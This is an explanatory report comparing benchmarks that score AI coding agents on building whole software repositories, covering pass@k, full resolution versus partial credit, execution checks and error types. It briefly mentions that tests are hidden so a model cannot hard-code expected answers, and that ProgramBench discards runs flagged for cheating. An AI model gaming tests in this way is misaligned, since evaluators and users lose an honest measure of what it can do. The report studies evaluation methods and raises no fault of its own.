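# Evaluating AI-generated code repositories: pass rates, execution, architecture conformance and difficulty levels

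## What is evaluated, and how an evaluation runs

A code repository is a whole software project, including its source files, configuration and the packaging that lets someone else install it. Language models and the coding agents built around them now write entire repositories from a written description. Researchers measure how good the results are with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a fixed scoring procedure. Usually the model writes the project, a script moves it to a fresh environment, and automated tests check whether the software behaves as the description requires. Some scores instead measure how closely the code's structure matches a design given to the model at the start.

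Earlier evaluations scored one function at a time. *RealBench* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that answers in HumanEval, a widely used benchmark of this kind, average 11.5 lines. To score one, the evaluator only has to call the function with a few inputs and compare the results with the correct values. The repositories in RealBench average about 1,200 lines across nine files. Checking each function separately is not enough for a repository, because errors can also arise in how the functions work together.

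### A project in four files

Take an invented example, a command-line tool called `expenses` that adds up household spending. It has four files:

- `ledger.py` defines two classes. An `Entry` holds a date, a category and an amount. A `Ledger` holds a list of entries and has a method, `total(category)`, that adds up the amounts in one category.
- `reader.py` opens a spreadsheet file and turns each row into an `Entry`.
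- `main.py` handles the command a user types, such as `expenses total food`, and prints the answer.
- `pyproject.toml` holds the packaging: the project's name, the outside libraries it needs and the command it installs.

The tool can fail even if the model writes sensible code in every file. If `main.py` calls `total` but the model named that method `sum_category` in `ledger.py`, the program crashes at the first command. If `reader.py` passes the amounts as text and `Ledger` requires numbers, the addition fails, although neither file looks wrong on its own. If `pyproject.toml` leaves out a library that `reader.py` imports, the tool runs on the machine where the model built it but fails on a machine without that library.

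Failures like these are common. In function-level benchmarks, most errors are failed assertions, where the code runs but gives a wrong answer. *NL2Repo-Bench* (2025), which covers whole Python libraries, traces a significant portion of its failures to import errors. Agents left out `__init__.py`, the file that marks a folder as a Python package, or mishandled the dependencies between modules, so code with sound logic would not load. Failures also often came from functions whose arguments did not match those used in the tests.

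A smaller share of the code in larger projects stands alone. Li and colleagues found that 45% of functions and methods across RealBench depend on no other code, compared with only 26% in repositories of 2,000 lines or more. About three-quarters of the functions in these larger repositories can therefore work only if other code works too.

### The terms

A test is a small piece of code that runs the software and checks the result. For `expenses`, a test might create a file with two food entries, 4.50 and 3.00, run `expenses total food` and check that the tool prints 7.50. A test suite is a set of tests. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) treats the suite as an executable check that a program agrees with its specification. In a repository benchmark, the specification is the document given to the model that describes what the software must do.

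*Prompting Large Language Models to Tackle the Full Software Development Lifecycle* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2024), whose benchmark later papers call DevBench, separates unit tests from acceptance tests. Unit tests check individual pieces of code. Acceptance tests use the finished software as a user would, through shell commands or a library's public functions. The difference matters when the model is free to organise its own code. A unit test of `Ledger.total` can run only if the model created a class called `Ledger` with a method called `total`, but an acceptance test that runs the command `expenses total food` works whatever the classes are called.

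Benchmark builders usually start from an existing human-written project, called the reference repository, and derive both the specification and the automated tests from it. They can also use the reference to confirm that working software can pass the tests. The model gets neither the reference code nor the tests. The tests are called hidden tests because the model cannot see them while it works, which prevents it from writing code that merely returns the expected answers.

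*Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes a task that shows how specification and hidden tests work together. It is built from tomli, a Python library that reads configuration files in the TOML format. One requirement given to the agent is that a caller may supply a converter for decimal numbers, and that whole numbers must bypass it. The agent also receives a second document, the Interface Contract, which fixes the exact form of the call as `loads(s, *, parse_float=float)`. A test that the agent does not see supplies Python's exact decimal type as the converter and checks that 0.1 comes back as exactly 0.1, without the small rounding error of ordinary binary arithmetic.

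In some benchmarks the model also receives a design as diagrams in UML, a standard notation for software structure. A package diagram shows modules and their dependencies. For `expenses` it would have a box for each of the three Python files, with arrows from `main` to `reader` and `ledger` and from `reader` to `ledger`. A class diagram shows classes with their attributes and methods. Here it would show `Entry` with the types of its date, category and amount, and `Ledger` with what its `total(category)` method accepts and returns. RealBench supplies both diagrams as structured text, with a sentence or so describing each class and method. Li and colleagues extracted the diagrams from finished repositories with a code-analysis tool and had programmers correct them, so the model receives a design that has already been implemented in a working project.

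The last term is the harness. A language model only produces text, and the harness is the program that gives it tools, runs its commands and controls when it stops. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) uses mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal harness, because this makes it easier to credit a result to the model. Zero2Repo runs its models inside Codex, Claude Code, OpenCode and Cursor, which are coding agents that working programmers use.

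### Three tasks called "repository-level"

Papers use "repository-level" for at least three different jobs, and they are not equally hard.

One is writing a single function inside an existing project. The model would get all of `expenses` except the body of `total`, which it would write. *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026) places RepoBench and CrossCodeEval, two benchmarks of line- and function-level completion, in this group. SWE-bench, where the model resolves a reported issue in a real codebase, is similar. The model has to search more and often edit several places, but the architecture, packaging and interfaces already exist.

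Another task is to fill in a code skeleton. Commit0, a benchmark of 54 Python libraries, deletes the bodies of functions and classes but keeps their signatures (the names and arguments) and short descriptions. Here the model would be given a `Ledger` class with an empty `total(category)` and would write everything inside. ProgramBench argues that such tasks don't test design, because the skeleton already determines what the parts are and how they divide the work. It also objects that if the model departs from the expected signatures, even sensibly, the tests cannot find its code and it gets no credit.

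The remaining task is to build a repository from an empty folder, which is the main focus of the rest of this report. The model must create every file and keep the files consistent with each other.

Researchers disagree about which tasks start from a skeleton and which start from an empty folder. *NL2Repo-Bench* describes its tasks as free of scaffolding and signatures. Yet its specifications include the expected directory structure and a guide to the functions and classes, whose signatures human experts check against the original code. Yang and colleagues therefore count it among the skeleton tasks. Both descriptions are partly right, because an agent in NL2Repo-Bench starts with no code and must get the imports and module structure right itself, but it makes few of the design decisions. RealBench leaves even fewer of these decisions open, because its class diagrams list the methods with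 their parameters and return types.

The other three benchmarks leave more of the design to the model. In E2E-SWE and Zero2Repo, the specification defines what users can access, such as public functions and commands, and the agent decides how to organise the code internally. In ProgramBench, the model gets a compiled program that it can run but not read, and has to reproduce its behaviour using any programming language and internal structure. A good result on RealBench is therefore hardly any evidence that a model can design a repository itself, though it is evidence that the model can implement a design it is given.

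### One evaluation from start to finish

E2E-SWE has the most complete procedure of the five, so suppose `expenses` were one of its tasks.

The run begins in a container, an isolated environment with its own file system, where the benchmark's builders have installed the programming language and every library the project needs. The agent starts with an empty workspace and a specification, typically about 17,000 characters long. Network access is off so that the agent can't download the original project.

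The agent then writes the code, creating files, running them, reading the error messages and revising, for up to four hours. It also has to write a short script, `setup.sh`, that installs the finished project, and it calls a submit tool when it is done. In Zero2Repo, agents submit by writing a one-line marker file, and an agent that finishes the code but never writes this file scores zero without any tests being run.

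Next the evaluation software copies the code into a fresh container. Ding and colleagues compare this to a user downloading and installing a project. This step removes build caches, scratch files and anything else left over from development. If `expenses` worked only because the agent had set a system option by hand without recording it, the tool stops working at this point.

The next step is installation, which the benchmarks handle differently. E2E-SWE runs the agent's `setup.sh`, and ProgramBench also uses a build script that the model wrote. Zero2Repo runs no installation or build step, so the submitted folder must already contain anything that needed building. According to the *Zero2Repo* paper, NL2Repo-Bench restores the reference project's own packaging before it runs the tests. With the same source code, a faulty `pyproject.toml` could therefore make `expenses` fail in E2E-SWE but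 have no effect in NL2Repo-Bench.

The hidden tests enter the container only at this point. The test program runs them and records a result for each. ProgramBench compares printed output, exit codes and changes to files with those of the original program, while NL2Repo-Bench runs the reference repository's own tests. Python's usual test tool, pytest, first loads all the test files, and errors during loading can stop the run before any test starts. *NL2Repo-Bench* therefore changed the procedure so that the tests that load still run, and a few broken imports no longer give a whole repository a score of zero.

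The final step turns test results into a score. Say the suite for `expenses` has 38 tests, the median in E2E-SWE, and the tool passes 36. Its test pass rate is 36/38, or about 95%. Under full resolution, where a task counts as solved only if every hidden test passes, it scores 0. The benchmark then averages the scores over its tasks. E2E-SWE uses full resolution and reports the average as Pass@1, the expected success rate of a single attempt.

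RealBench has a simpler setup, with no agent or workspace. Li and colleagues send the model a prompt with the requirements and diagrams, and the model replies with the text of the files, either all at once or one file per request. The model never runs its code, so it has no chance to notice that `main.py` calls a method that does not exist. Part of any difference between results on RealBench and the agent benchmarks may come from the model being unable to test and revise its code.

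### What the five benchmarks give and ask

| Benchmark | Date | Tasks | Languages | What the model receives | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo-Bench | December 2025 | 104 | Python | One specification, with directory structure and a guide to functions and classes | No single threshold; main score is the test pass rate, averaged over tasks |
| ProgramBench | May 2026 | 200 | Mostly Rust, Go and C/C++; the model may use any language | A compiled program and its documentation | Every hidden test passes |
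| RealBench | July 2026 | 61 | Python | Requirements, package diagram and class diagram | No single threshold; five separate scores |
| E2E-SWE | October 2026 | 186 | 11, with Python the most common | One specification | Every hidden test passes |
| Zero2Repo | October 2026 | 17 | Python, TypeScript, Go, C, C++ and Zig | Requirements document and Interface Contract | Every hidden test passes |

RealBench gives each repository five scores. Three measure whether the parts named in the design exist, whether they run, and whether they pass their tests. People assign the other two, which measure how well the whole repository matches its requirements and how well it matches its design. The score for matching the design, Architecture@1, ranges from 0 to 4.

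The language column describes the reference repositories, which are unevenly spread across languages. More than half of the E2E-SWE tasks come from Python projects, as do nine of the 17 in Zero2Repo, which has one or two tasks in each of its other languages. *SpecFirst* (2026), a later study that uses ProgramBench's 200 tasks, counts 107 reference programs in Rust, 46 in Go, 45 in C or C++, one each in Java and Haskell, and none in Python.

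Repository size varies even more. The median reference repository has about 7,400 lines of code in E2E-SWE and 8,600 in ProgramBench, whose repositories range from 212 lines to 2.7 million. RealBench and NL2Repo-Bench both sort their tasks into difficulty levels by line count, but they use different cut-offs, so a project of 2,500 lines would be in the top level in RealBench and the middle one in NL2Repo-Bench.

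## Pass@1 and the other scores built from tests

Papers report both the test pass rate and full resolution as percentages, under similar names such as "pass rate" and "Pass@1". Two similarly named scores can therefore be far apart even when the test results are the same, like the 95% and the 0 for `expenses`. The name Pass@1 comes from research on single functions.

### The formula for pass@k

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced the standard way to estimate it, along with OpenAI's Codex model and the HumanEval benchmark. In that paper, an attempt succeeds if the function passes all its tests, and a HumanEval problem has about eight.

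If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, and attempts are independent, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Since p is unknown, pass@k has to be estimated. An evaluator could make exactly k attempts at each problem and record whether any succeeded, but one yes or no per problem is a very noisy measurement. Chen and colleagues instead make n attempts, usually many more than k, and count the number c that succeed. They then calculate the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain at least one success.

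There are C(n, k) ways to choose k attempts out of n. A group contains no success only if all its members come from the n − c failures, and there are C(n − c, k) such groups. The estimate is whatever remains:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

If fewer than k samples fail, every group of k contains a success, so the estimate is 1. A benchmark's score is the average of the estimates for its problems.

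Suppose an agent builds `expenses` four times and only the second build succeeds, so n = 4 and c = 1. For k = 1, the formula gives a pass@1 of 1 − 3/4 = 0.25. For k = 2, there are six pairs of builds, and three of them leave out the second build (1 and 3, 1 and 4, 3 and 4), so pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 0.5.

The counting formula is right on average, because the expected share of all-failing groups is exactly (1 − p)^k. Chen and colleagues found that putting c/n in place of p in the earlier expression gives too low an answer on average. For pass@2, that would give 1 − 0.75² = 0.4375, which is lower than the 0.5 from counting.

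When k = 1, the formula becomes 1 − (n − c)/n = c/n, the share of attempts that succeeded. Most repository benchmarks report only this case, since a single attempt can take an agent hours. Ding and colleagues ran each model four times on all 186 tasks of E2E-SWE, or 744 runs per model. The best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 67.7%, so about 504 of its runs succeeded. Zero2Repo runs each task once, so the estimate for a task can only be 0 or 1.

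Pass@k with k above 1 counts a task as solved if any of the k attempts passes the hidden tests. Only the evaluator has those tests, so a user with three builds of `expenses` and no tests has to choose one without knowing which passed.

Snorkel AI (2026) ran each agent three times on its coding benchmark, Senior SWE-bench, and also reported pass@3, the share of tasks that the agent solved at least once, and pass^3, the share that it solved all three times. The gap between them shows how much depends on luck. An agent that always solves the same half of the tasks and never solves the others scores 50% on pass@1, pass@3 and pass^3. An agent with a 50% chance of solving each task on every run also has an expected pass@1 of 50%, but its expected pass@3 is 87.5% and its expected pass^3 is 12.5%. Anyone who plans to leave an agent working unsupervised would much prefer the first agent.

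### Three percentages from the same test results

The formula doesn't define what counts as a success. For a function with eight tests, it is usually enough to know whether the code passes all of them. A repository can have hundreds of tests, and researchers combine the results in three ways. Suppose there are N tasks, and the software for task i passes Pᵢ of its Tᵢ hidden tests.

- Full resolution is the number of tasks where Pᵢ = Tᵢ, divided by N.
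- The test pass rate averaged over tasks is the sum of the fractions Pᵢ/Tᵢ, divided by N.
- The test pass rate pooled over all tests is the sum of all the Pᵢ, divided by the sum of all the Tᵢ.

A model might pass all 10 tests on one task, 38 of 40 on a second and 105 of 350 on a third. It would fully resolve one of the three tasks, or 33.3%. Its pass rates on the three tasks would be 100%, 95% and 30%, which average 75.0%. With the tests pooled, it would pass 153 of 400, or 38.3%. The table also shows how each score changes when the model improves in one of two ways.

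| Tests passed | Full resolution | Averaged over tasks | Pooled over tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10/10, 38/40, 105/350 | 33.3% | 75.0% | 38.3% |
| 10/10, 40/40, 105/350 | 66.7% | 76.7% | 38.8% |
| 10/10, 38/40, 280/350 | 33.3% | 91.7% | 82.0% |

If the last two failures in the middle task are fixed, full resolution doubles and the other scores barely change. The pooled rate more than doubles if most of the largest task starts working, but full resolution does not change.

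E2E-SWE's Pass@1 and the "pass rate" in Zero2Repo's results table both measure full resolution. *NL2Repo-Bench* uses "pass rate" for an average over tasks that includes partial credit. A Zero2Repo pass rate of 88% and an NL2Repo-Bench pass rate of 40% therefore measure different things, and the gap between them is little evidence of progress. RealBench's test score also gives partial credit, so a repository with some broken parts still earns credit for the parts that work.

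Pooling gives the most weight to the tasks with the most tests, and the number of tests can vary widely between tasks. ProgramBench has 248,853 tests across 200 tasks, with between 224 and 14,645 tests per task. In a pooled score, the task with the most tests would count for 5.9% of the result and the one with the fewest for 0.09%. In an average over tasks, each would count for 0.5%.

The choice of score can also change which model comes first. In the 2025 results of NL2Repo-Bench, an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best average, 40.2%, and fully passed 3 of the 104 projects. Another model averaged 37.0% but fully passed 5. Ranking by projects fully passed would therefore have put a different model first, though a difference of two projects is much too small to show that the model that passed 5 was better at finishing them.

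### Near misses in Zero2Repo

Newer models produce the same kind of reversal at scores much closer to the maximum. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues published Zero2Repo results for 18 combinations of model and harness, with one run per task. GPT-6 Astra in the Codex harness came first, solving 15 of the 17 tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode solved 14, and the two weakest combinations solved one each. The paper ranks combinations by tasks fully solved, but it also gives the percentage of tests passed for each run, so readers can calculate the average percentage for each combination. The averages for five of the 18 follow.

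| Model and harness | Tasks solved, of 17 | Test pass rate, averaged over tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 15 | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, OpenCode | 14 | 99.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra, OpenCode | 12 | 99.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, OpenCode | 9 | 99.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol, Codex | 9 | 91.2% |

GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode has a higher test average than Claude Opus 5.5, although it solved two fewer tasks. The top three are within 0.2 points of each other, so the average hardly separates them. Some of the difference in tasks solved also comes from the harness and from chance, since each task was run only once. Lower in the ranking, full resolution doesn't show the difference between Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Both solved nine tasks, but Sonnet's failures were all fairly close to passing, while GPT-6 Sol passed fewer than half the tests on two tasks.

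The 18 combinations produced 306 runs, of which 134 solved the task. In another 121, the agent submitted a repository that did not pass all the hidden tests. Most of these were near misses, with 95 passing at least 90% of the tests, 80 at least 95%, and 23 at least 99%. Claude Opus 5.5 failed one task, a tool that detects patterns in prose, after passing 387 of 388 tests. The leading combination failed only two tasks, passing 505 of 507 tests on a library for the YAML data format and 308 of 320 on a navigation filter written in C.

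No agent solved the navigation filter task. Claude Sonnet 5.5 in OpenCode, which solved only nine tasks overall, came closest, passing 316 of the 320 tests. Yang and colleagues have not yet traced individual failed tests to their causes, so the four failures might be as minor as a slightly wrong output format or as serious as a filter that gives a vehicle the wrong position.

The remaining 51 runs were never fully judged. In 28 of them the agent reached the two-hour limit, 19 ended without a submission, three stopped when the model's reasoning hit a token limit, and in one the hidden tests were interrupted. All 51 score 0, but readers can't infer anything about the code from that score.

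Models with the same score can fail for different reasons. Qwen3.8 Max and GPT-6 Sol, both in OpenCode, each solved six of the 17 tasks. GPT-6 Sol submitted a repository for every task, and 11 of them failed the tests. Qwen3.8 Max submitted only six repositories, all of which passed every test. Ten of its other runs hit the time limit, and one ended without a submission.

### Why longer test suites are harder to pass in full

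The chance of full resolution falls as the number of tests in a task rises. Suppose a repository has a 99% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. Its chance of passing all 38 tests in a typical E2E-SWE suite is 0.99³⁸, or 68%. The chance drops to 4% for the navigation filter's 320 tests and to about 0.04% for 770 tests, the median in ProgramBench.

By the same calculation, a repository has an even chance of full resolution if its probability of passing each test is 98.2% with 38 tests, 99.8% with 320, or 99.9% with 770. A small increase in that probability can therefore greatly increase the chance of full resolution, particularly on long suites.

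Real test failures are not independent, because one mistake can break many tests. If `reader.py` skips the last row of every spreadsheet, for example, every test that checks a file's total fails. Failures therefore cluster in some tasks and leave others with none, so full resolution is higher than the simple calculation predicts from the same test pass rate.

The Zero2Repo results show this bunching. The paper gives suite sizes for five tasks, which total 1,882 tests. GPT-6 Astra in Codex failed 14 of these tests, 12 in the navigation filter and 2 in one other task. If the 14 failures had been spread at random across the tests, the chance of none landing in the other three tasks would be about 1 in 100,000. The failures are bunched partly because some tasks are harder than others, but that also contradicts the assumption that every test has the same 99% chance of passing.

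*ViBench 2.0* (Catasta, 2026) provides similar evidence from outside the five main benchmarks. It describes a benchmark that the coding platform Replit uses to choose its models. Agents build 17 web products through 241 successive feature requests, and another agent then uses each finished product in a browser, following 544 test plans. A build passes only if every plan does. The three strongest models passed up to 98% of the plans, but at most 65% of their builds passed. If each plan had a 98% chance of passing, independently of the others, about 52% of builds would pass with 32 plans, the average per product. The observed 65% is higher, as expected if failures bunch in the same builds, but this is only a rough check because the two maximums may come from different models and products differ in how many plans they have.

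Whatever the correlation, adding a test to a suite can turn a solved task into an unsolved one, but never the reverse. A longer suite may also check more behaviour, in which case the lower score is deserved. Still, a full-resolution score is hard to interpret without knowing how many tests the suites contain.

### ProgramBench

ProgramBench has the longest test suites of the benchmarks here, and its first results were the lowest. The agent has to rebuild a compiled program that it can run but not read or decompile, because Yang and colleagues restricted the file permissions. The agent has no internet access and can take up to 1,000 steps in six hours.

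Unlike an E2E-SWE agent, a ProgramBench agent has to discover much of the required behaviour itself. The documentation lists the commands and options, but to learn the details, the agent runs the original program on inputs it chooses and looks at the results. The four models that Yang and colleagues examined most closely spent 23% to 34% of their actions doing this.

#### How an agent wrote the tests

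The tests come from fuzzing, which means running a program on many varied inputs to see what it does. Yang and colleagues used an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write them. The agent could read the source code and the project's existing tests, which the models under evaluation never see. It ran the original program on different inputs and turned the behaviour it recorded into tests. It also measured line coverage, the share of source lines that run at least once during testing, and wrote more tests to reach the lines it had missed.

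An agent working like this can produce many nearly worthless tests, such as ones that only check whether the program exits without an error, which almost any program will pass. Yang and colleagues therefore used an automatic checker to flag weak tests and had the agent rewrite them. To measure the effect, they ran the suites on a dummy program that does nothing useful. On average, the dummy passed 18.5% of a suite's tests without the checker and 3.7% with it. They then deleted the tests that the dummy still passed and any that the original program did not pass every time.

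In a sample of 100 projects, the finished suites covered an average of 79.7% of source lines, compared with 56.8% for the developers' own tests. The comparison slightly favours the generated tests because many projects have no suite that tests the whole program. In 12 projects that do, the averages were 62% for the generated tests and 66% for the developers'. A rebuilt program can still pass every test but behave differently from the original on untested inputs. It can also be far slower, since the tests check only behaviour.

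#### Two thresholds

ProgramBench's main score, "% Resolved", is the percentage of tasks where the software passes every test and nobody has flagged the run for cheating. Yang and colleagues added a looser score, "% Almost", for tasks where the software passes at least 95% of the tests. The median task has 770 tests, so an almost-resolved program can fail 38 of them, which is the total number of tests in the median E2E-SWE suite.

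When the paper came out in early May 2026, none of the nine models it tested had resolved any task. Claude Opus 4.7 almost resolved 3.0% of them, or six tasks, compared with 2.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, 1.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0% for the other six models, which were from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families.

The limits on steps and time do not explain the poor results, since agents chose to submit in 98.1% of the 1,800 runs and only one run used all 1,000 steps. Some agents stopped very early. GPT 5.4 ran a median of 17 commands per task and wrote nearly all its code in one go, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran a median of 868. Roughly the same tasks were hard for every model, and all of them did better on small utilities such as the file finder fzf than on the video tool FFmpeg or the PHP interpreter.

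Claude Opus 4.6 fully resolved 22.6% of tasks in E2E-SWE but none in ProgramBench. Both evaluations used a simple harness, and the median reference repository is about the same size in each. Most of the gap probably arises because ProgramBench's test suites are about 20 times longer and its agent has to discover the behaviour that an E2E-SWE specification describes. The published results do not show how much each difference contributes.

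The scores stayed at zero for about a week. On 12 May, *The first ProgramBench task was just solved by GPT 5.5 high/xhigh* (Lieret, 2026), a post by one of the benchmark's creators, announced that GPT-5.5 had solved a task at two reasoning-effort settings, writing the program in C at one and in Python at the other. Lieret added that at the higher setting GPT-5.5 was significantly better than Claude Opus 4.7 on every metric.

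The one solved task out of 200 (0.5%) was evidence that a model that sees only the program and its documentation can pass at least one of these suites. John Yang, the paper's lead author, told Snorkel AI in an interview that month that he saw ProgramBench as a natural successor to SWE-bench. He said models had become so good at fixing individual issues that the question now was whether they could put together a large application.

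The paper's zero scores come from nine models from the spring of 2026, which did not include GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, the leaders in Zero2Repo. Such scores can rise very quickly. On the public products in ViBench 2.0, Catasta found that pass@1 rose from 3% to 53% over three releases of one model family, while the cost per build fell by more than half. Quoting the May figures as the limit of what agents can do now would be a mistake.

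### The dispute over partial credit

Researchers disagree about whether software that passes most of its tests should get partial credit. Ding and colleagues give it none in E2E-SWE. They argue that a repository is one integrated product, and that a single missing behaviour can make it useless even if most tests pass. For example, `expenses` would be unusable if it crashed on opening a file, even if it calculated every total correctly.

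They also object that the share of tests passed depends on how many tests the test author wrote for each behavior. Suppose `expenses` rounds amounts incorrectly but does everything else right. If one of its 38 tests checks rounding, it scores 97%. With 12 rounding tests instead of one, the same program would pass 37 of 49 tests and score 76%. Under full resolution, it scores 0 in both cases.

This second argument identifies a real defect in test pass rates, and people who work with ProgramBench have run into it.

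Vetto's *ProgramBench Vetted*, a set of 50 tasks in the same format, adds controls against duplicated tests, which count one behaviour several times in a program's score. Duplicates do not affect full resolution, because copies of a test pass or fail together.

Ding and colleagues' other points are weaker. They say that full resolution gives each task equal weight, but so does a test pass rate averaged over tasks. A missing behaviour can ruin a program, but the tests aren't labelled by importance, so full resolution counts a crash on opening a file and a misplaced comma in a help message as the same failure.

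Partial credit is most useful when models solve very few tasks. In May 2026, all nine models in ProgramBench had a full-resolution score of zero, so that score could not rank them, but their test pass rates differed considerably. The Zero2Repo figures for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol show that even when models solve more tasks, equal numbers of solved tasks can hide very different failures.

Training is another reason to look beyond all-or-nothing scores. Developers often train a model by rewarding its successful attempts at tasks. If the reward is all-or-nothing, a model that passes 387 of 388 tests gets the same reward as one that never submitted. Yang and colleagues make this point about Zero2Repo and suggest separate diagnostic rewards for the two cases. Vetto likewise values ProgramBench's format for training because its many small checks can be used to reward partial progress.

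Partial credit also reduces the effect of faulty tests. Under full resolution, one wrong test is enough to fail a whole task. In E2E-SWE, though, where the builders looked hard for such tests, an audit suggested that removing them would change only 16 of 744 outcomes.

Yang and colleagues take a middle position in ProgramBench. They publest test pass rates but recommend them only for comparing models, because one failed test can point to a fundamental flaw and the percentage does not reliably track how much of the program works. That seems right. A 95% test pass rate is good evidence that a model did better than one with 60% on the same tasks, but poor evidence that 95% of the software is usable. For someone who wants to install and use the result without repairs, full resolution is the closer measure.

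In *NL2Repo-Pro*, a newer benchmark, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2026) look for a better unit of scoring than the test or the whole task. They object that a single verdict on a task misses how much of the software works, while a test pass rate can overstate it. Their 150 tasks come from libraries with a median of 74,000 lines of code, roughly ten times the median in E2E-SWE. Each task has a separate specification for every feature and an overview of which features depend on which. In `expenses`, the totals depend on reading the file, so if the file reader is broken, the user gets no working totals, even if `Ledger` adds correctly and passes all its own tests.

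## Completion and execution: whether the code exists and runs

A test can fail because the function it calls is missing, crashes or returns the wrong answer. The test pass rate counts all three failures the same way. In RealBench, Li and colleagues try to distinguish them by checking whether each component of a repository (a class, method or function) exists, runs and passes its tests.

The completion rate is the share of the components in the design that appear in the generated code. The execution pass rate is the share of components that run without an error. Suppose the design for `expenses` lists ten components and the model writes all but `total`, for a completion rate of 90%. If two of the nine crash, seven run, so the execution pass rate is 70% when counted against the ten in the design. The tests then measure how many of those seven give correct answers.

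The paper uses two sets of names for these measures. Its definitions and main results table use "execution pass rate", while its discussion and a later table use "Execution@1", along with "Completion@1" and "Pass@1". The "@1" means that each model wrote each repository once. All three measures are averages that include partial credit, so an Execution@1 of 80% does not mean that 80% of repositories run.

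The definition of execution is also rather loose. The paper doesn't specify which inputs a function should be run with. Loading a file without an error is a much weaker check than calling every function in it. Li and colleagues say the measure focuses on correct syntax, but one of their examples of an execution error would appear only when something calls the function, so they seem to mean the stronger check.

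### JavaBench and the compiler

Li and colleagues took the idea of successive checks from *JavaBench* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark built from four programming assignments in an introductory Java course. All four are games, such as a text version of Sokoban. The model gets a skeleton with some method bodies replaced by "TODO" comments and has to write the missing code. Completion@k measures whether it did so, Compilation@k whether the resulting project compiles, and Pass@k whether it passes the tests. Incomplete code counts as failing to compile, and code that doesn't compile counts as failing its tests.

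Compiling is a demanding check in Java because the compiler confirms, before the program starts, that every class and method the code mentions exists and that the types match. Python leaves most of these checks until the program reaches the relevant line. *Reproduction Test Generation for Java SWE Issues* (2026) explains that a Java test that uses a missing class or function causes a build error, whereas the same mistake in Python usually causes an error at run time. For example, a Python version of `expenses` that mixes up `total` and `sum_category` starts normally and crashes only when someone asks for a total, while a Java version would not compile.

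Cao and colleagues give examples of generated code that the compiler rejected. In one, the code created an object from an abstract class, which exists only for other classes to build on. In another, the code read a private field directly instead of calling the method that returns the field's value.

They also varied how much generated code had to work together, and found that classes that worked within human-written code often failed alongside other generated classes. When they put one generated class at a time into the human-written project, 65% of the projects compiled and the pass score was 64%, averaged over five models, mostly from 2023, and three ways of generating the code. When they replaced every class that a given test involved, 23% compiled and the pass score fell to 18%. When a project consisted entirely of generated classes, no model produced a correct one, although 282 students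 had averaged 91% on the same assignments.

In the one-class setting, nearly all the code that compiled also passed, so compiling was a good predictor of passing. The RealBench results show that Python code can run and still be far from passing.

### What running the code catches

The clearest execution error in RealBench is a circular import. A model wrote a file, `quantum_comm.py`, that begins by importing a class from `entanglement_manager.py`, which begins by importing the class `QuantumComm` from `quantum_comm.py`. When a test loads `quantum_comm.py`, Python starts loading `entanglement_manager.py` before it has defined `QuantumComm`, so the second import fails and loading stops with an error. Each file looks fine on its own, and a completion check would find both classes.

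A single syntax error, such as a missing bracket, prevents Python from loading a file, so every component in that file fails to run, including those the model wrote correctly. A low execution rate can therefore come from many small faults or from one fault in an important file.

Li and colleagues' other example, which they describe as incorrect attribute use, is doubtful. The generated function runs the command `iwconfig` through Python's `check_output` and then calls `decode()` on the result. They say this is wrong because `check_output` returns a string, which has no `decode()`. By default in Python 3, however, it returns bytes, and `decode()` is the normal way to turn bytes into text. The function could still fail on a machine where `iwconfig` is not installed, but that would be a problem with the environment. Incorrect attribute use is still a real kind of mistake. If `reader.py` tries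 to read `price` from an `Entry` whose attribute is named `amount`, Python raises an error when it reaches that line.

Code can run without crashing and still give the wrong answer. In another RealBench example, a function does its calculation but has no `return` statement, so Python returns the empty value `None`. Only a test that expects 2 exposes the fault.

Empty functions are harder to classify. One model produced a class called `AutonomousNavigation` whose methods for calculating a direction, moving and checking for arrival contained only `pass`, Python's instruction to do nothing. These methods exist, and calling them causes no error. Li and colleagues list the case under completion errors, but their definition of the completion rate covers only whether components are present. A checker that looks for names would give this class full marks for completion, and it would probably get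 them for execution too.

A stricter completion check would catch `pass` but could still miss a placeholder that returns a value. Cao and colleagues found one in a board game, where the method for listing a player's available moves returned an empty list. The method counted as complete and it compiled, but the game crashed when it tried to pick a random move from the empty list.

### What the errors were

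Li and colleagues also sorted the errors that appeared when they ran RealBench's tests.

| Error | Share of errors | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|
| AssertionError | 54.3% | The code ran and gave a wrong result |
| TypeError | 14.3% | A call did not match the function's parameters |
| SyntaxError and IndentationError | 9.1% | Python could not load the file |
| Seven other types | 22.3% | Various |

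More than half of the errors therefore came from code that ran far enough to produce an answer. The type errors often arose because the model renamed a parameter, changed its type or left out a default value, so calls written for the original design failed.

The paper attributes the poor quality of generated components to "grammar and logic errors", but logic errors appear to have been the much larger problem in these figures. However, the figures are shares of logged errors, and functions in an unreadable file cannot run, so many of the wrong answers they would have given may go unlogged. Cao and colleagues found a similar pattern in Java, where failed assertions made up 51% of test errors, but their count excludes syntax errors because code that did not compile was never tested.

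### The RealBench results

RealBench tested six models released in 2024 and 2025, so its scores are out of date, but they still show how much the measures can differ. The table gives results for three of the models on Level 4, the ten largest repositories. Each model wrote each repository both in one reply and one file at a time.

| Model and method | Completion | Execution | Test pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
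| GPT-4o, all at once | 92.15% | 81.45% | 13.51% |
| GPT-4o, file by file | 90.26% | 48.69% | 15.48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, all at once | 90.21% | 72.15% | 14.30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, file by file | 84.61% | 57.49% | 15.11% |
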